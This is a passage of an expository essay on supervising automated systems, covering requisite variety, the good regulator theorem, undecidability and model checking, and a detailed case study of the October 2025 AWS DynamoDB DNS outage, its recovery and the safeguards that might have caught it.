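Suppose the server racks in the example have their own fans, which turn a rise of 2 degrees into 1, 4 into 3, 6 into 5 and 8 into 7. The operator now faces only four situations, and the same backup unit reduces them to two outcomes, 1 and 3 degrees. Here k is 2, and the bound is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

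In exchange, the operator can't tell from the temperature alone whether the fans are already compensating for a fault. A room that is 5 degrees too warm may have a 5-degree fault and idle fans, or a 6-degree fault and fans already at work. If the fans are close to their limit, the next fault could be much worse than the operator would expect from the temperature. The operator therefore needs a reading of how much capacity the fans have left, but not the speed of each fan.

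Some critics think the law exaggerates how many responses a regulator needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet copes with many kinds of food and poison. It doesn't have to tell the poisons apart, because leaving works for all of them. The example doesn't refute Ashby's theorem, which excludes tables where one move produces the same outcome for many disturbances. But it does show that a supervisor facing many possible dangers doesn't necessarily need as many responses.

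### What the Conant–Ashby theorem does not prove

A supervisor also has to match responses to situations. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, are often taken to have proved that this requires a model of the whole system. Their theorem is narrower. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, and they prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

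h: S → R

from the system's states, S, to the regulator's actions, R. In other words, it always does the same thing in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. Choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy, so this regulator was not optimal. If the two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without changing the outcome. Repeating this for every state leaves one action per state.

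Conant and Ashby's theorem does not prove their title's claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A "model" in their sense can also be very simple. The rule "start the backup unit if the room is 5 degrees too warm" counts as one because it maps states to actions, but an operator can follow it without understanding cooling. Low entropy also does not guarantee good results, as with the lifts that bunch together.

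*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. One premise is that the probability of each state stays the same or changes only slowly. A system that reorganises itself can change these probabilities abruptly and enter states that were not on the list.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove more broadly that whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of good states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they are partly the observer's interpretation. Good performance therefore does not show that a controller contains a model anyone could usefully read. Neither theorem shows that a human supervisor must understand every detail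 of a system to keep it within limits.

### Behaviour that only running the system reveals

Langton's ant shows how little a complete description of a system's parts may reveal about the whole. The ant follows two rules, about turning and changing colours. *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018) reports that, from a blank grid, its "highway" begins at step 9,977. From then on, the ant repeats a 104-step cycle that moves it two squares diagonally each time. Every simulation that began with a finite number of black squares has ended this way, but as Etse points out in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (2026), nobody has proved that this always happens.

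Running such a program is informative, but it is hard to know when to stop. In one variant, the ant goes straight ahead on every 41st step instead of turning. It wanders for 280,085,922 steps before it starts a highway. An engineer who stopped the simulation after 100 million steps would probably conclude that it never settles. A computer can run 280 million steps quickly, but a real system that took one step a minute would need more than 530 years.

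Results from one starting point may not apply to another. *Sideways on the highways* (Lutfalla, 2025) describes a six-colour variant of Langton's ant that builds a highway from some starting patterns and an ever-growing rectangle from others.

Even so, mathematicians have proved that the original ant always leaves any finite region. Etse proved that it leaves a region of d squares within 2^d steps, and that it leaves a strip two squares high and n squares long within 6(n − 1) steps. For a strip of 20 squares (n = 10), the general bound is 1,048,576 steps and the strip bound is 54. Someone who only needed to know when the ant would be out of that strip could rely on the strip bound without being able to predict the ant's path.

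### What no general checker can decide

A program that could inspect any controller and determine whether it is safe might spare engineers long simulations. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026), a physics paper, explains that a common way to prove another problem undecidable is to encode the halting problem in it.

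The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice used this idea in the early 1950s to prove that no general checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends on what programs do rather than how they are written, provided that some programs have it and others lack it.

No program can determine, for every possible traffic-light controller, whether it will ever turn all the lights at a junction green. Given any program P, an engineer could write a controller that keeps the lights red while it runs P and turns them all green if P stops. Checking that controller would reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P.

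*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes statements that a single example can establish, such as that some input breaks a given program. If a tester finds that input, anyone can confirm the fault by running the program. But no finite number of passed tests can prove that a program is safe on infinitely many inputs.

Rice's theorem applies only to checkers that must give a correct answer about every possible program. Engineers can avoid it by supervising a restricted system. If a controller has a finite number of states, a model checker can in principle examine them all, as Güdemann and colleagues did for the robot cell. A checker can also answer "not proved", and engineers can refuse any program that gets this answer, although this means they will reject some safe programs.

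For finite systems, size is usually a more serious obstacle than undecidability. Ten junctions with 16 settings each have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A checker that examined a million combinations a second would need 13 days for ten junctions and about 38 billion years for 20. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model or check the junctions in groups, and the proof doesn't cover any interaction they leave out. Similarly, restricting the system can often postpone the limit described in the "get-stuck" argument about notations beyond the system's working life.

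### How Amazon's automation deleted its own addresses

The failure in Virginia began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces it to the automated system that manages addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service and changes them often, as it adds capacity or equipment fails, so people could not approve each change.

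One program, the DNS Planner, monitored the equipment and regularly produced a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three others, the DNS Enactors, each ran in a separate group of data centres and carried out the plans. The Planner handled the monitoring, analysis and planning stages of the standard feedback loop, and the Enactors handled execution.

The failure required an unlucky sequence of events:

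1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up process to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor finally replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
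5. The clean-up process deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use, and with it every machine address in the record.

The deletion left the automation's records inconsistent, which prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Having three Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one data centre, but not against a fault in the procedure all three followed. In Ashby's terms, the automation had no response to this disturbance, so people had to supply one.

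### Fourteen and a half hours of recovery

AWS engineers identified the DNS records as the source of the trouble after 50 minutes. By 1.15 a.m. their temporary fixes had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the DNS information by 2.25 a.m., but the disruption did not end until 2.20 p.m. because the database failure had upset other automatic processes.

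| Period (Pacific time) | What customers lost | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. to 2.40 a.m. | Connections to DynamoDB | Restored the DNS records |
| 11.48 p.m. to 1.50 p.m. | The ability to start new virtual servers reliably | Limited requests and restarted managing programs |
| 5.30 a.m. to 2.09 p.m. | Some connections through load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines | Switched off automatic failover |

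The trouble with virtual servers came from a process that checks each physical server every few minutes and renews a "lease" on it. Without a valid lease, a physical server cannot accept new virtual servers. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the process tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

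This can stop all progress. Suppose, to simplify, that the process handles 600 attempts a minute and each is valid for five minutes. Anything behind the first 3,000 in the queue expires before its turn. If the process still spends time on expired attempts while new ones join the queue behind them, it may soon be handling only expired ones. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4.14 a.m. and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5.28 a.m.

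The load balancers failed because another automatic process treated healthy servers as faulty. It put new virtual servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so the servers failed health checks. The process repeatedly removed machines and put them back, and an automatic failover then took more working capacity out of service. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched the failover off, and the healthy machines returned to service. The engineers could do this because the load balancers could run without the failover, which is the independence that Richter and Prothmann require of a working system.

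The means of intervention were less independent, and an emergency control is not much use if it depends on the system it is meant to control. Besides the damage to AWS's internal tools, some customers could not sign in to the console they use to manage their services, and others could not open support requests.

### Which safeguards might have caught it

A model checker could have found the fault. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled a simplified version of the system with one Planner and two Enactors, and specified that the plan in use must never be deleted. The checker, which stored 23,201 states, found a sequence that broke this rule. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began its clean-up, the slower one applied plan 3, and the clean-up then deleted plan 3.

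Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, and finding the fault depended heavily on the choice of what to model. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a second model, whose first version treated each Enactor's work as a single uninterrupted step, so the fault could not occur. It appeared only when the modeller divided the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Engineers who had made the same simplification before the outage would have obtained a valid proof that did not apply to the real system.

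A result checker like the one that guards the robot cell might have blocked the deletion, even if nobody had foreseen the sequence, by enforcing the rule that DynamoDB's main address must always lead to at least one machine. But it would have had to cover the clean-up process as well as new plans, and to make each check and the change it permits a single indivisible step. The first Enactor's check failed because too much time passed before the Enactor acted on it.

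The outage would probably have been shorter if the system had kept a copy of the last working plan and restored it when the record became empty. Customers might then have received some slightly outdated addresses, which is much better than receiving none. An observer could also have measured how far each Enactor lagged behind the newest plan, but this would have helped only if the delay lasted long enough for a person or program to respond.

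AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide after the failure. Before restarting them, it planned to correct the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, and to test how the lease process recovers. The last measure is especially sensible because recovery put a load on that process that did not occur in normal operation.

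### Slow drift

The Virginia failure was obvious within minutes, but a system can also move away from its purpose so gradually that no single change looks wrong. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes how small harms add up over many adaptations, since each adaptation usually serves one goal, such as keeping a service available, and may slightly harm others, such as keeping costs low.

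Suppose a web service adds suppliers each month to stay available, and each time its running costs rise by 2 per cent. An alarm that sounds when costs rise 5 per cent from the previous month will never go off, even though costs double in three years. If it compared each month with the first, it would sound in the fourth month. Owners therefore need a fixed baseline as well as recent readings, and should change the baseline only by an explicit decision, or it will drift along with the system.

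Drift can also affect the safeguards. Bellman and colleagues observe in their 2008 chapter that living things lose parts they don't maintain, as astronauts lose bone and heart muscle in weightlessness. They want engineered systems to assemble structures as needed, often only for as long as the situation requires. This saves resources, but a system that dismantles idle parts could also remove an emergency stop or fallback controller that has gone unused for years. Engineers should exclude such safeguards from reorganisation and test them regularly.

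### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

When designers leave, their successors inherit the program but often not the reasons behind it. Shaw (2025) argues in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* that the usual methods for building adaptive systems, including the monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop, do not require designers to explain how their systems achieve control. A design can contain all four steps even if nobody has shown that its actions are strong enough to reach the goal or that the system will stabilise after repeated corrections.

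Shaw asks designers to show that the target is achievable, that control actions move the system towards it, and that they still do so despite outside disturbances. Designers should also state how well each measurement reflects the system's actual state. Amazon's Enactors failed on this last point because they checked whether a plan was newer than the one in use, and that check was reliable only if the Enactor finished quickly. If the designers had written down an assumption about the longest safe delay, later engineers could have tested it.

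The evidence that designers neglect these questions is limited. Shaw's position paper draws on long experience and discussions with other specialists, and it does not count how many designs omit their assumptions. The questions can also be difficult to answer. Control theory provides complete guarantees for simple feedback loops, but Shaw considers a complete analysis infeasible for the richer relations in modern adaptive software. Designers who answer honestly would sometimes have to record that an assumption is untested.

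### Linked systems with no common owner

AWS owned all the automatic processes that failed in Virginia, so its engineers had the authority to switch them off, restart them and limit incoming work. When separate organisations own the linked systems, each of these steps may need someone else's agreement. Self-improving system integration aims to let systems connect and adjust to one another while running. In a 2018 review of research on it, Bellman and colleagues conclude that standard integration testing is no longer feasible for such systems, because the goals, connections and even the participants keep changing.

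If each of 20 systems changes once a week and its engineers retest it with each of the other 19, they have to run 380 tests a week. These tests would still miss problems that arise only among three or more systems.

Some connections between systems may not appear on any diagram. Bellman and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems that someone has linked on purpose from systems that affect each other only because they share an environment. For example, a building's heating and a company's car chargers might both switch on when electricity is cheap. Their combined demand could raise the price, so both switch off, the price falls, and the cycle repeats. Each system would pass its own tests, and neither operator would see the cause in their own records.

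Systems can have hidden dependencies even when one company owns them all. For about an hour and a half during the Virginia failure, some users of Amazon's Redshift database could not run queries in any region of the world. A defect had made Redshift rely on a service in Virginia to look up its users.

Bellman and colleagues treat integration as a continuing task, so they want systems to keep checking for such influences during operation. The 2018 review also describes programs that rate one another's reliability and form groups that exclude faulty or hostile members. These methods can limit the damage from a bad member, but they do not determine who is responsible when every member works correctly and the combination causes harm.

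A system could also disconnect itself from the others to stop a failure from spreading. Bellman and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that this can help, but knew of no study of it in their own. Disconnecting might protect one owner while depriving another of a service it needs. The owners would have to agree in advance on who may cut a connection and what each system must still be able to do alone.
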